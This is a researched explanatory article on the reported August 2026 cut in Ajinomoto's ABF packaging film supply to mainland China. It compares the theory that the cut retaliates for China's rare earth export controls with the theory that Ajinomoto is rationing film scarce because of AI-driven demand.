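# Ajinomoto's reported cut in chip packaging film supply to China

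## The packaging film, its maker and the report of August 2026

In mid-August 2026, reports emerged that the Japanese company Ajinomoto had told its customers in mainland China that it would supply them with 30% less Ajinomoto Build-up Film (ABF). ABF is a thin resin sheet that insulates the copper wiring in the packages of most high-performance processors. Ajinomoto, a food company best known for its seasonings, makes nearly all the film of this kind that the world's chip industry uses. The company is not known to have publicly confirmed the cut.

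Two published accounts suggest different motives for Ajinomoto's reported cut. On the technology site Tom's Hardware, James (2026), in *Ajinomoto reportedly cuts ABF chip packaging film supply to China by 30%*, placed the cut after "Beijing's rare earth export curbs". Analysts at the Chinese broker Zhongtai Securities wrote in a research note of 25 November that Ajinomoto gave "expected insufficient capacity" as its reason. The summary of the note published by the Chinese financial portal 中金在线, *中泰证券：AI封装升级驱动 供给刚性缺口下国产替代窗口已至* (2026), does not mention rare earths.

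### What the film does

A processor has too many electrical contacts, too close together, to sit directly on a circuit board. Early processors had about 40 contacts. By about 2021, when 吴 (Wu Zheng) wrote a history of ABF from material on Ajinomoto's website, they had about a thousand. A package substrate, a small multilayer board with fine contacts on top and coarser ones underneath, sits between the chip and the circuit board. Its wires are crowded together beneath the chip and spread apart on the way down to match the spacing of the solder balls that join the package to the circuit board. Engineers call this spreading fan-out. It is the purpose of the film's many layers, according to 中财网's *AI算力爆发驱动ABF膜量价齐升 国产替代加速* (2026), a Chinese financial news item of 15 August.

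The substrate needs several layers of wiring because wires in the same layer cannot cross without touching. ABF is the insulating film between these layers. It is also the surface on which the substrate maker forms the next set of wires, and it suits that job because a laser can work it easily and copper will plate directly onto it.

The substrate maker starts with a stiff core that already has wiring. It lays a sheet of film on each face of the core, presses the sheets down under vacuum so that no air stays trapped, and cures the resin with heat. A laser then drills tiny holes through the hardened film down to copper in the layer beneath. The maker plates copper onto the surface and into the holes, connecting the new wiring to the old. One sheet of film with its copper wiring is a build-up layer, and the maker repeats these steps to add another on top.

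In layer shorthand such as "9-X-9", the first nine is the number of build-up layers on one side of the core, the last nine is the number on the other, and X is the number of layers in the core, which varies by product. A 9-X-9 substrate therefore has eighteen build-up layers, each needing one piece of film. Zhongtai's analysts cite forecasts by Ibiden, a Japanese substrate maker, in which an advanced substrate of 2025 has this structure and measures 80 by 80 millimetres. Each piece of film then covers 64 square centimetres, so one package uses 1,152 square centimetres of film, not counting waste, which is a little less than a sheet of A3 paper. For 2028, Ibiden forecasts a larger substrate with a 12-X-12 structure.

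Most of the film goes into flip-chip ball grid array (FC-BGA) packages, which hold most server processors and AI chips. "Flip-chip" means that the chip lies face down with its contacts against the substrate, and the "ball grid array" is the pattern of solder balls on the package's underside. The Korean journalist 이 (2026) wrote in July, in *아지노모토 ①버릴 뻔한 조미료 부산물, AI 칩 떠받치다*, that the film lies under every advanced AI chip, whether designed by Nvidia or by a big technology company for its own use. According to Ajinomoto figures quoted by Zhongtai's analysts, servers and network equipment rose from 40% of the film's use in the 2017 financial year to 70% in the 2025 financial year, while personal computers fell from 45% to 20%.

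### Who buys it

Ajinomoto sells film to substrate makers, who turn it into substrates for the products of chip companies such as Nvidia, so the chip companies are not its direct customers. According to DIGITIMES's *Ajinomoto raises ABF substrate film prices 30%*, Ajinomoto notified substrate makers of a price rise, and Taiwanese substrate makers confirmed it. Wang (2026), in *AI chip demand revives co-investment deals as ABF substrate capacity fills*, reported on 5 August that Nvidia, its rival AMD and the largest cloud companies were booking capacity for ABF substrates through 2028.

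Ajinomoto's notice to the substrate makers is easy to confuse with the August report because both contain the figure 30%. The notice concerned the price of the film from the third quarter of 2026, while the August report concerns the quantity supplied, and only to customers in mainland China.

Those customers are most probably substrate makers in mainland China. A film shortage would affect chip companies only through them, as fewer or later substrates, and a Chinese chip designer that buys its substrates from Taiwan or Japan would not be one of those customers. However, Zhongtai's analysts say Ajinomoto also deals directly with chip companies when it develops new film, so that it knows early what their next packages will need.

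### How a seasoning company came to make it

ABF grew out of work on the by-products of food manufacture. In the 1970s Ajinomoto began looking for uses for some of them, and its researchers studied how amino acid chemistry could contribute to epoxy resins, a family of plastics that set hard when cured. Some of the resulting substances had properties that suited electronics. By the 1980s, before it entered the chip business, the company was filing patents on resins for the electronics industry.

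In 1996, a processor manufacturer approached Ajinomoto about a film insulator. The industry then usually used liquid insulators, known in the trade as inks. Spreading and drying an ink slowed production, brought in impurities and left by-products that harmed the environment. Koji Takeuchi, who had joined Ajinomoto in 1970, took charge of the project. Shigeo Nakamura, a researcher with three years at the company, did much of the work of finding a recipe. After many failures, he settled on a resin that needed deep refrigeration. The team also had to find a machine that could press the film onto a board. The team finished a prototype in four months.

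Finding a buyer took far longer. Takeuchi and Nakamura took samples to a large electronics company, where the man at the gate directed them to the canteen when he heard the name Ajinomoto. The company had sent out many requests, and its representative was surprised that only Ajinomoto had come back with an actual sample, but the company did not order. Tadahiko Yokota, another of the developers, warned Takeuchi that the team would fall apart if he gave up on the film. Takeuchi continued the work with a smaller group until the autumn of 1998, when a supplier to a leading semiconductor company became interested. The film was first adopted in 1999.

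The canteen story comes from Ajinomoto itself and sounds like a company legend. Its chronology has some support outside that account, since 吴 also found a patent application that Nakamura and Yokota filed in May 1996 for an adhesive film to go between the layers of printed wiring boards.

Nakamura is now Ajinomoto's chief executive. The film business belongs to a subsidiary, Ajinomoto Fine-Techno, which is buying land in Gifu Prefecture for another factory. Construction is to start in 2028 and production in 2032, according to TrendForce's *Ajinomoto Boosts Chip Materials Business With ¥1.2B Land Buy for 2032 Plant* (2026). Business was good when the cut was reported. Wang (2026) reported in *Ajinomoto rides advanced packaging boom as ABF demand surges* that the company had raised its full-year forecast on 6 August because demand for AI servers was lifting sales of its electronic materials.

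### The 95% share

Writers on ABF usually put Ajinomoto's share of the world market above 95%. 中财网 used the figure on 15 August 2026, James used it on 19 August, and Zhongtai's analysts repeated it in November. Neither 中财网 nor the published summary of Zhongtai's note gives a source for it, so these writers may all be repeating one estimate rather than drawing on separate measurements. Nobody in the trade seems to dispute it.

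The 95% figure must refer to build-up insulating film in general, because ABF is a registered trademark of Ajinomoto and the company's share of ABF itself is therefore 100%. Another Japanese company, Sekisui Chemical, sells its own build-up film. 中财网 cites a research estimate that the worldwide market for build-up film was worth about 4.1 billion yuan in 2024, which is small for a product so many processors depend on.

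James and Zhongtai's analysts both add that China's self-sufficiency rate, the share of mainland demand for such film that mainland producers meet, is below 5%. Ajinomoto's 95% is a share of the world market, so the two figures are not parts of the same total. Neither is Ajinomoto's share of the Chinese market, which would be the most useful figure for judging the cut.

### Where the August report came from

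The Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES was among the first established outlets to cover the subject. On the afternoon of 18 August, Li (2026), in *China's AI chip ambitions collide with Ajinomoto's 95% grip on ABF film*, described ABF as "the latest pressure point" in China's drive for self-reliance in semiconductors. The headline and opening are about Ajinomoto's dominance and do not mention the claim of a 30% cut, which had by then been circulating among Chinese retail investors for four days.

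The earliest known trace of the report is a post on the stock forum of Eastmoney, a Chinese financial site, at 11:13 on Friday 14 August. The anonymous user 神秘冷艳的西洲 (2026) wrote in *日本味之素对大陆减产ABF膜30%，ABF膜的国产替代再加强莲花控股#激智科技* that Ajinomoto was cutting ABF for the mainland by 30% and that this strengthened the case for Chinese replacements. The rest of the post is just the names of three listed Chinese companies. It appeared on the board for one of them, Lotus Holdings, whose affiliate Niufeisi (纽菲斯) makes a product intended to replace ABF. The clipped wording suggests that the user was passing on a headline or a broker's message, but the user gave no source, and the first publisher is unknown.

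The story changed slightly with each retelling. In *什么瞎寄巴猜找理由，星期五为什么那样抢货？*, posted on Saturday, 股友0Z1119O973 (2026) attributed Friday's rush for Lotus shares to a 30% reduction in Ajinomoto's exports and said this amounted to an export restriction. In *日本味之素对华ABF膜减供三成，加用量爆增，后期涨价预期。子公司ABF膜中端量产*, posted early on Tuesday 18 August, some seven hours before Li's article, 重在X选择 (2026) wrote that supply to China had been cut by 30% and expected prices to rise. The first user's verb, 减产, literally means a cut in production.

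A company can supply less film to one group of customers without making less overall. "Export restriction" would ordinarily suggest a government decision, and none of the three users gave any evidence of one. They were also writing for people who held, or might buy, shares in a company that stood to gain from the news. Their posts show little more than that the claim was circulating by 14 August. Some of what Chinese investors were reading did not yet include it. The 中财网 item, from the day after the first post, covers demand for ABF and the progress of Chinese substitutes but does not mention a cut.

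The claim took its now familiar form in James's article of 19 August, which said that Ajinomoto had "reportedly" told mainland customers it would reduce supply. A week later the South Korean business daily Edaily reported a related claim from unnamed industry sources, that Ajinomoto had recently decided to prioritize AI and other high-specification products because it did not have enough film for everyone. Under that decision Ajinomoto would rank orders by product, whereas the reported cut depends on the customer's country. Both accounts could be true, or one might be a garbled version of the other.

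Zhongtai's note came last and is the most specific, since it is the only one that gives a stated reason. The analysts put "expected insufficient capacity" (预期产能不足) in quotation marks, which suggests they were quoting a text, perhaps Ajinomoto's notice or an earlier news story about it, but they do not identify the source. In the standard cautions at the end, they warn that the public material behind the note may be out of date and that third-party data may be distorted.

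### What the accounts leave out

Nobody has explained what the 30% is a percentage of. Suppose a substrate maker received 100 rolls of film in 2025 and ordered 150 for 2026. A 30% cut from last year's deliveries would leave it with 70 rolls, and it would have to make fewer substrates. A 30% cut from the order would leave it with 105, slightly more than it received the year before. The two readings differ this much because demand for the film was growing fast in 2026. Zhongtai's analysts describe a reduction in the volume supplied to mainland customers, which suggests the first reading but doesn't confirm it.

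The analysts also don't say what day the cut was to begin or end, though they date the notice to August. They put the wait between order and delivery at more than six months, so a cut in new orders from August would not affect deliveries until 2027. But a cut in shipments already due could have hurt buyers immediately.

Zhongtai's analysts do not specify grades of film or name any customers. Ajinomoto's film goes into both personal computers and AI servers, so a 30% cut would affect a Chinese maker of AI chips differently depending on which use bore the loss. The analysts also do not make clear whether each customer is to lose 30% or whether that is the average across all of them. "Mainland customers" could mean Chinese-owned substrate makers or every substrate plant on the mainland, whoever owns it.

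The closest Ajinomoto has come to addressing this was in June, two months before the reported notice. Nakamura said then that existing capacity would meet demand until 2030, according to DIGITIMES's *味之素看好ABF需求至2030年 AI需求引爆擴產不輕言漲價* (2026), though he expected AI-related demand to grow faster. He has also said that the 2032 factory could open earlier if customers needed it, according to Digital Today's *Ajinomoto plans major capacity expansion as demand surges for ABF material*. His June statement is hard to reconcile with an August notice citing a lack of capacity, unless the company's forecast changed considerably over the summer.

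## The case that the cut answers China's rare earth controls

From the end of 2025, China sharply reduced exports to Japan of several metals that Japanese companies need for magnets and parts of chipmaking machines. In August 2026, Ajinomoto reportedly reduced its supply of ABF, a chip packaging film, to China. Several facts fit the view that the second event was a response to the first. The reported cut applied to mainland China, which makes very little such film, so it would be an effective target for a Japanese supplier that wanted to retaliate. Such a supplier would also have a motive to tell customers that it lacked capacity, because a company that openly punished China could expect Beijing to punish it in turn.

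Yet nobody is known to have made this argument outright. James came closest, in an article that Tom's Hardware tagged "trade war", but his headline gives only the order of events. Li gave no reason for a cut. News of the rare earth squeeze and of the film did appear in the same week. TrendForce's *China Rare-Earth Curbs Send Japan Dysprosium Imports Down 82% in 1H26* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Japanese business paper Nikkei, came out on 17 August, two days before James's article.

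### From licences to a ban

China's controls on these metals did not begin as a measure against Japan. In February 2025 China added certain products of five metals, including tungsten, to its list of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. On 4 April it added products of seven of the 17 metallic elements called rare earths. These included dysprosium, which is used in the magnets of electric car motors, and yttrium, whose oxide protects components inside chipmaking machines. The April rules were retaliation for President Trump's new tariffs, according to *China’s New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

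The Chinese exporter must obtain a licence from the commerce ministry. The Japan External Trade Organization (2025), in *レアアースとレアメタルに関する中国の輸出管理の動向*, set out the procedure for Japanese companies. The exporter submits the contract, a technical description of the goods, details of the importer and a certificate stating who will use the goods and for what. The ministry should normally decide within 45 working days, or about nine weeks. If customs officers suspect that an unlicensed shipment needs a licence, they can also hold it until they settle the question. Customs in Xiamen fined one company 81,000 yuan for declaring about $37,600 worth of magnets as iron magnets when they contained dysprosium.

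These general rules have already caused trouble in Japan. A shortage of Chinese magnets temporarily held up production at some large carmakers, even though magnet makers had ample stocks of rare earths, according to Mizuho Bank's *レアアースのサプライチェーン強靭化を支える企業戦略* (2025).

The quarrel with Japan started in November 2025, when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi angered Beijing by suggesting that Japan's military could intervene if China used force against Taiwan (Chan and Yamaguchi, 2026, *Japan cries foul as China slaps 99.2% import duty on key chemical*). From December, Chinese exports to Japan of dysprosium, terbium and gallium, a minor metal vital for chipmaking, stopped, and only a few tiny shipments of yttrium oxide got through, according to Chinese customs data in Reuters' *China squeezes Japan over rare earths in repeat of 2010 showdown* (2026). Trade in these materials had therefore nearly stopped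 before China announced any measure against Japan.

On 6 January 2026, China announced a ban on exporting dual-use items to Japanese military users, for military purposes, or for any other purpose it judged to strengthen Japan's military capabilities. It tightened the controls twice more in February, targeting large companies including the shipbuilding and aero-engine divisions of Mitsubishi Heavy Industries. The Chinese foreign ministry said the aim was to stop Japan's "remilitarisation", according to *中國1至9月稀土釔對日出口驟減98%* (2026), a report by 俄羅斯衛星通訊社, the Chinese-language service of the Russian state agency Sputnik. *中国对日稀土出口骤降8成，日企慌神* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网, likewise treats the curbs as a countermeasure that Japan brought on itself.

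On paper, a Japanese company that makes magnets for family cars could keep buying rare earths from China. Two days after the announcement, Deutsche Welle covered media reports that China was already tightening rare earth exports to Japan more widely, and noted Beijing's position that the ban concerned only military companies. Both could be true because of how the licensing procedure works. A magnet alloy may pass through several companies before it reaches a finished product, and some of those companies may supply both carmakers and the armed forces. The Chinese exporter has to vouch to an official for a use it may not know about, and the official may refuse or take a long time to decide.

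Bai Zhuoshi's *Rare Earth and Southeast Asia* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, emphasizes this discretion, arguing that because the scope of the ban was unclear, companies producing for civilian markets could also see their orders delayed. Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *What are the implications of China’s latest rare earth export restrictions* likewise describes stricter licence reviews for Japan than for other destinations, and a risk that ports would detain shipments. Bloomberg Government's *Xi Is Testing Japan’s Ties With Trump in Latest Trade Battle* (2026) gives an estimate that the ban could affect 40% of China's exports to Japan.

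Proterial, a magnet maker that supplies Toyota, Honda and Nissan, obtained export licences for some shipments up to November 2025. TrendForce reported that the company had received no new ones by July 2026, although the nominal wait is nine weeks.

### What Japanese companies lost

Japan imported 13 tons of dysprosium in the first half of 2026, 82% less than in the first half of 2024, and none in four of the six months. Its imports of yttrium oxide fell by 74% to 204 tons. Nikkei, which published these figures, used 2024 as the base year, before the general licensing rules of 2025. The percentages therefore combine the effects of those rules and of whatever China did to Japan in particular.

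Chinese customs figures show that China had yttrium to export but sold almost none of it to Japan. From January to September 2026 it exported 18 tons of yttrium oxide to Japan, down 98% from 887 tons in the same months of 2025. Its total exports fell by only 26%, to 934 tons, according to Kyodo figures relayed by Sputnik. Excluding Japan, exports rose from roughly 375 tons to 916. Part of that rise was a recovery in sales to the United States, which had collapsed in 2025, but exports to Germany and South Korea also grew.

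Other countries made up only a little of the loss. *中國稀土管制致釺價暴漲174倍 日本供應鏈急尋解方*, by the Taiwanese journalist 吳 (2026), put Japan's total imports of yttrium oxide over those nine months at 294 tons, down 70%. If Chinese and Japanese customs count in the same way, other countries supplied about 276 tons, up from about 90 a year earlier. That increase replaced only about a fifth of what China had stopped sending. In September yttrium cost $1,087 a kilogram in Europe, about 174 times its price at the end of 2024.

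Replacing dysprosium is even harder. Lynas, an Australian company that Japan has helped fund, produced a combined 8 tons of dysprosium and terbium in the first quarter of 2026. In 2024, China sent Japan about 14 tons of the two each month.

Mitsui Kinzoku, a Japanese materials company, had planned to make rare earth materials for chipmaking equipment in Fukuoka from Chinese yttrium. It could not get enough, so it had little to export and was considering closing a rare earth sales office it had opened in China only in April. Shin-Etsu Chemical stopped taking new orders for magnets containing dysprosium, one of its Western customers told Reuters. TDK, which makes electronic components, is a less clear case. Its chief financial officer, Tetsuji Yamanishi, said in February that procurement had reached an "extremely difficult stage" (Okasaka and Nussey, 2026, *Japan’s TDK says affected by China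 rare earth curbs, making diversification push*). But he dated the problem to 2025, before the ban, and TDK was keeping up production from its stockpile. By May the company did not expect any major impact.

The grievance was spreading among companies. Sugiyama and Suzuki (2026), writing for Reuters in July, counted nearly 200 filings to the Tokyo Stock Exchange in May and June that mentioned rare earths. In more than two-thirds of them, companies warned that export controls were hurting them or might do so. By then, watchmakers and medical device makers were raising the subject.

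The chip industry, though, had suffered less by August than the import figures suggest. AGC, a glass and chemicals company that uses yttrium to coat parts of chipmaking equipment, had had no disruption to its production. Nikkei found that the shortage was not yet a significant bottleneck for Japan's makers of such equipment, though their stocks were dwindling. In November the memory chip maker Kioxia still reported no stoppages. The Financial Times wrote on 20 October that Japan would run out of yttrium within months, but the chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, denied it two days later. Kihara had a reason to deny it, since an admission would have shown Beijing that the pressure was working.

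### Tungsten and dichlorosilane

A shortage of tungsten, which is not a rare earth, threatened chipmakers more directly. They use a gas made from it, tungsten hexafluoride, to form the microscopic connections inside advanced chips. Japan's tungsten imports from China in April 2026 were half the 2025 monthly average, according to Nikkei Asia figures cited in Main's South China Morning Post article, *Do China’s export curbs on tungsten threaten Japan’s AI chip supply chain?* The price of the gas tripled in a year to more than 1,700 yuan a kilogram, partly because chipmakers wanted more of it. Central Glass and another large Japanese producer had warned customers including Samsung that they might have to suspend production of the gas in July.

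That is the best evidence that China was hurting Japan's chip materials industry shortly before the reported ABF cut. It also supports the retaliation argument in a way that rare earth magnets do not, because the injured companies are in roughly the same business as Ajinomoto's film subsidiary.

China also put pressure on another Japanese chip material, dichlorosilane, by taxing imports of it. Chipmakers use the gas to lay down thin films of silicon and other materials, and Japan is the leading producer of the ultrapure grade. China opened an anti-dumping investigation into Japanese dichlorosilane in January, within hours of announcing the dual-use controls. On 8 September it began requiring importers to leave cash deposits of up to 99.2% with customs, pending a final ruling. Shin-Etsu Chemical is one of the affected exporters. Kihara protested and said that Tokyo would "respond appropriately".

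These deposits came more than three weeks after the first trace of the ABF report, so they cannot have provoked the cut, although the investigation could have. China accepted higher costs for its own chipmakers by making a Japanese chemical almost twice as expensive to import. Beijing might have hesitated to do that if it had feared that Japanese suppliers were about to withhold materials.

### Whether the controls reach the film

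China's controls are unlikely to have forced the cut by leaving Ajinomoto short of an ingredient. ABF consists mainly of epoxy resin and fine silica powder, and neither is among the items that the Japan External Trade Organization lists as newly controlled in 2025. The metals China restricted earlier, such as gallium and germanium, are not known ingredients either. Ajinomoto keeps its exact recipe secret, so the film could contain a controlled additive. But a shortage of that additive would leave less film for all customers, and would not explain why the company singled out those in China.

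If the controls did lead to the cut, somebody must have decided to retaliate. It could have been the Japanese government or Ajinomoto.

### The government and the precedent of 2010

Japan has no known export control on ABF, and a formal one would be hard to keep secret because exporters would have to be told about it. Japan's known responses to the rare earth squeeze have all aimed to reduce its dependence on China. It has released stockpiles, supported recycling, subsidised mines and refineries, and agreed with the United States and the other G7 countries to coordinate supplies. An official could still have privately asked Ajinomoto to cut supply. This version of the argument is the hardest to disprove because such a request would leave no public trace, but there is no evidence for it.

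The Japanese government also had reasons to be careful. In 2024, when Japan was considering further limits on sales of chipmaking equipment to China, senior Chinese officials repeatedly threatened severe economic retaliation, according to Fortune (2024). Toyota privately warned the government that China might cut off the minerals that carmakers need. By August 2026 China had carried out much of that threat, which made it less of a deterrent, but China could still retaliate further. In May it was still exporting normal quantities of finished rare earth magnets, and Benchmark Mineral Intelligence put China's share of Japan's magnet imports at a third. Japan's trade minister, Ryosei Akazawa, travelled to China for meetings that month, the most senior Japanese official to do so since the quarrel began. A covert cut in ABF would have put the magnet supply and the talks at risk.

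Japan had been through a similar disruption in 2010, when Chinese rare earth exports to Japan fell sharply during a dispute over the islands that Japan calls the Senkaku and China the Diaoyu. Chinese officials denied that there was an embargo, but changes in export procedures held the shipments back. Takeshi Higashifukasawa, chief economist at Mizuho Research Institute, told Sugiyama and Suzuki that the short episode cost Japan about 0.9% of its GDP.

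The events of 2010 give some support to the argument that the cut is retaliation. They show that a supplier country can cut off a material for political reasons while giving a harmless explanation, and a notice citing lack of capacity would be the same method used against China. Japan's later actions support the argument less. Japan built up stocks, invested in mines abroad, and developed recycling and substitutes. RSIS's commentary estimates that it reduced its dependence on Chinese rare earths from 90% to between 60% and 70%. None of the responses that Bai describes involved withholding a Japanese product from China.

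The 2026 dispute differs from the 2010 one in ways that might have changed Japan's mind about retaliating. China's 2010 restriction was informal and soon ended, while the 2026 restriction was a published measure that named Japan and was still in force ten months later. Bai argued that controls of this kind are easier to maintain and adjust, so Japan could not wait for them to pass. This gives Tokyo a stronger motive to retaliate, but it does not explain why the government would do so secretly or through a food company. When Japan tightened controls on chip materials for South Korea in 2019, it did so openly.

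The timing does little to support this explanation either. Dysprosium exports stopped in December and the ban came in January, so if Tokyo or Ajinomoto was responding to those measures, it waited until August. Shrinking stocks could explain the delay, but no event in the dispute is known to have prompted a decision that month.

### What Ajinomoto would gain

Ajinomoto would gain very little by acting on its own. If the cut persuaded Beijing to release more dysprosium and yttrium, companies such as Proterial and Mitsui Kinzoku would benefit, while Ajinomoto bore the cost. Beijing would also need to know what it had to do to get the film back. Ajinomoto is not known to have made any demand, and the reason it reportedly gave its customers concerned factories.

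A cut could hurt Ajinomoto considerably, because it helps the company's future competitors. The Korean journalist 이 wrote in July, in the second part of his article on the film, that Ajinomoto had refused to raise prices steeply because it was concerned about how long its monopoly would last. Digital Today similarly reported that the company was putting expansion ahead of price increases. Ajinomoto did raise the price by 30% for the third quarter, but customers who pay more can still get the film. A shortage forces them to try Chinese substitutes, which a company anxious to prolong its monopoly would normally avoid.

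Retaliating against China during the August 2026 shortage would have cost Ajinomoto much less revenue than doing so in a year of weak demand. Edaily reported that the company's ABF lines were running at virtually full capacity in the second quarter. If Ajinomoto can sell every roll it makes, it can sell the film it withholds from a Chinese substrate maker to one in Taiwan, South Korea or Japan, and its revenue hardly changes. But the same shortage would have forced it to give some customers less than they wanted even if China had not restricted rare earths.

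## The case that Ajinomoto is rationing scarce film

Ajinomoto may have been unable to fill all its orders in August 2026. If so, it had to cut supply to some customers, with or without a political motive. AI packages use far more ABF than the personal computer packages that once took most of it, and the company's lines were reportedly close to full. On this reading, Ajinomoto was giving its real reason when it reportedly notified mainland Chinese customers that it did not expect to have enough capacity.

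The best support for the view that Ajinomoto is rationing scarce film is Edaily's report of 26 August, *'Insulating Film' Emerges as a New Bottleneck for AI Chips* (Song, 2026), which said the company was putting AI and other high-specification products first. The report does not mention China or a 30% cut, so it was probably not repeating the claim that had been circulating among Chinese investors for twelve days.

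If Ajinomoto fills AI orders first, a small shortage can become a large cut for everyone else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it can make 100 rolls a month and receives orders for 115, of which 65 are for AI and other high-specification products. It fills those 65 completely and has 35 rolls left for customers who ordered 50. Those customers get 30% less than they ordered, although the overall shortage is only 13%. Mainland substrate makers would face this larger cut if most of their film went into simpler products, as would makers of simple substrates in other countries.

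Ajinomoto has a financial reason to favour film for advanced packages, which is more profitable. As sales shifted towards it, the profit margin on ABF rose from 30% in the 2018 financial year to over 50% in 2025, according to Quartr's *Ajinomoto (2802) Investor update summary* (2026), a machine-written digest of a company briefing.

### Why demand outruns the number of chips

Ibiden forecasts cited by Zhongtai's analysts show how film use can grow much faster than chip sales. Ibiden expects the advanced package to grow from 80 by 80 millimetres in 2025 to 110 by 110 in 2028, and from nine build-up layers a side to twelve. The later package has 1.89 times the area and 1.33 times as many layers. Each layer covers the whole area, so the two increases multiply, and the package needs 2.52 times as much film. The table applies the same calculation to the size and layer count that Ibiden expects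 after 2030.

| | 2025 | 2028 | After 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package size | 80 × 80 mm | 110 × 110 mm | at least 130 × 130 mm |
| Build-up layers, both sides | 18 | 24 | 28 |
| Area of one layer | 64 cm² | 121 cm² | 169 cm² |
| Film per package, without waste | 1,152 cm² | 2,904 cm² | 4,732 cm² |
| Compared with 2025 | 1 | 2.52 | 4.11 |

If chip companies bought the same number of these top packages in 2028 as in 2025, they would need two and a half times as much film. They could buy 60% fewer packages before film use dropped below its 2025 level. This is why the analysts Song cites think demand for substrates could keep rising even if AI server sales disappoint.

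A March 2026 presentation by Palliser Capital, a London investment fund and one of Ajinomoto's 25 largest shareholders, gives package sizes and layer counts for three processors. The package of an Intel processor for personal computers measures 42.5 by 37.5 millimetres and has 10 layers. Nvidia's Blackwell measures 80 by 75 millimetres with 14 layers, and Rubin Ultra, a later Nvidia product, measures 155 by 75 millimetres with 18. Based on area multiplied by number of layers, one Rubin Ultra package needs about 13 times as much film as the Intel one. A film maker whose customers switch from personal computers to AI servers can therefore run out of capacity even if the number of chips falls.

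Palliser's layer count for Blackwell is lower than Ibiden's for a package of almost the same size. Ibiden's specification may therefore describe the most demanding products of its year. If so, the average AI package uses less film than the table suggests.

Large packages also waste more film in the factory. Substrate makers build many substrates on one panel and then cut them apart. Song cites figures from the Korean broker Meritz Securities for a panel 515 millimetres square, which holds 270 substrates of 830 square millimetres each but only 20 of 10,000 square millimetres. The larger substrate has 12 times the area of the smaller one but takes up 13.5 times as much of the panel. This is because big pieces leave more unused space around them, and the maker has to lay film over most of that space too.

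Faults add to the waste, and one in the last layer ruins all the film beneath it. Palliser puts the yield of large substrates with many layers at about 80%, so a maker has to start about five to get four good ones. Each usable substrate therefore takes about a quarter more film than its dimensions alone would require.

Zhongtai's analysts forecast that world demand for ABF will grow about 31% a year, from 14.17 million square metres in 2024 to 41.24 million in 2028. They expect the share of AI-related uses to rise from 30% to 68%. AI would account for almost nine-tenths of the increase, growing from about 4.3 million square metres to 28 million, while all other uses together would grow from 9.9 million to 13.2 million.

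This estimate comes from a broker's note that promotes the opportunity for Ajinomoto's Chinese rivals, which looks better if the shortage is bigger. Palliser likewise expects Ajinomoto's film sales to grow by more than 30% a year for two years, but its figure measures revenue, not area, and it also stands to gain if investors believe the film is scarce. Ajinomoto itself forecasts that servers and network equipment will take between 75% and 85% of its film in 2030, up from 70% in the 2025 financial year. This is consistent with the other two estimates, but Ajinomoto's forecast doesn't give a total.

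Forecasts for single products vary widely. Song reports an expectation that substrates for chips such as Nvidia's Feynman, due in 2028, will have three to five times the area of those for chips released in 2026, while Ibiden's figures imply less than a doubling over three years. A change of material is also unlikely to bring relief soon. The analyst Ming-Chi Kuo expects that if glass enters chip packages by 2028, it will probably work alongside ABF rather than replace it, according to Digital Today.

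### A factory plan made for slower growth

Ajinomoto makes the film in Kawasaki, near Tokyo, and in Showa, a village in Gunma Prefecture. The Gunma plant began operating in 2025, according to Quartr, and the company plans to expand it in stages until 2030. Ajinomoto is also paying about 1.2 billion yen for land in Gifu Prefecture, where it plans to build a third plant for growth after 2030.

Ajinomoto made its current expansion plan when it expected much slower growth. In spring 2025 it intended to raise capacity by 50% by 2030, according to TrendForce's *Japanese Firm Ajinomoto to Invest JPY 25 Billion by 2030* (2025). At the time, it expected sales of its functional materials, mainly ABF, to grow by more than 10% a year. The plan fitted that forecast, because sales growing at 10% a year take a little over four years to rise by half. But in the year to March 2026 sales grew by 31%, to 100.7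 billion yen, as TrendForce reported in May, and at that rate they would rise by half in a year and a half.

Film for AI packages costs more, so sales in yen can rise faster than square metres of film, and the physical shortfall is smaller than these growth rates suggest. Even so, a threefold error in a growth forecast would leave most factories short.

A lack of money did not limit Ajinomoto's expansion. Functional materials earned 54.6 billion yen of operating profit in the year to March 2026, 30% of the group's total from 6% of its sales. Sources disagree about whether the 25 billion yen planned for expansion covers everything from 2023 to 2030 or comes on top of another 25 billion already spent. Either way, the total is less than one year's operating profit from the business.

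A recent slump may explain why Ajinomoto did not build faster, since it gave the company reason to add capacity in small steps. According to Palliser's presentation, sales of functional materials fell from 70 billion yen in the 2022 financial year to 61 billion in 2023, and profit fell from 37 billion to 28 billion. Ajinomoto could not easily speed up afterwards, because the Gifu plant will take about four years from the start of construction to the start of production.

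Quartr's summary also says that Ajinomoto can increase production by moving from one shift to several, which casts doubt on the claim that the factories were full. A line that is full on one shift is idle for much of the day, and adding shifts requires no new construction. If Ajinomoto had this spare capacity in August, it could have made more film instead of cutting anyone's supply.

The reserve may be harder to use than it looks. Ajinomoto's own plants make only the varnish, the liquid resin mixture that becomes the film, and outside companies carry out the other steps. A second shift of varnish workers would not increase film output unless those contractors could also handle more, and new workers would need training. Extra shifts could plausibly relieve a shortage within months but not within weeks. Quartr's summary is dated 1 September 2026, which may not be the date of the briefing,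 and by August the company may already have been using some of the extra hours.

Meanwhile, large buyers had been booking ahead. Palliser wrote in March that delivery times had doubled because of AI demand. By November, according to Zhongtai's analysts, customers had locked in part of Ajinomoto's output until 2027. Flora Wang reported that the chip and cloud companies reserving capacity through 2028 were also pressing suppliers to start planning expansion for 2029 and 2030.

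It is unclear whether those reservations cover film or only finished substrates. The headline of Wang's article refers to substrates, but its opening sentence refers to the film. The effect on other buyers may be similar either way. A substrate maker that has promised Nvidia substrates for 2028 will try to secure the film for them, and any film it secures is unavailable to customers who order later.

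### What Ajinomoto said in June

The main objection to the rationing explanation is that Nakamura, Ajinomoto's chief executive, said in June that the company could meet demand until 2030. DIGITIMES reported that Ajinomoto's present capacity was sufficient until then. Digital Today reported that the company expected to be able to meet demand until 2030, with more uncertainty afterwards if AI grew faster than expected. In Digital Today's version, Nakamura could have been including capacity from the planned 50% expansion, which Ajinomoto did not yet have. DIGITIMES's version is much harder to reconcile with a shortage two months later.

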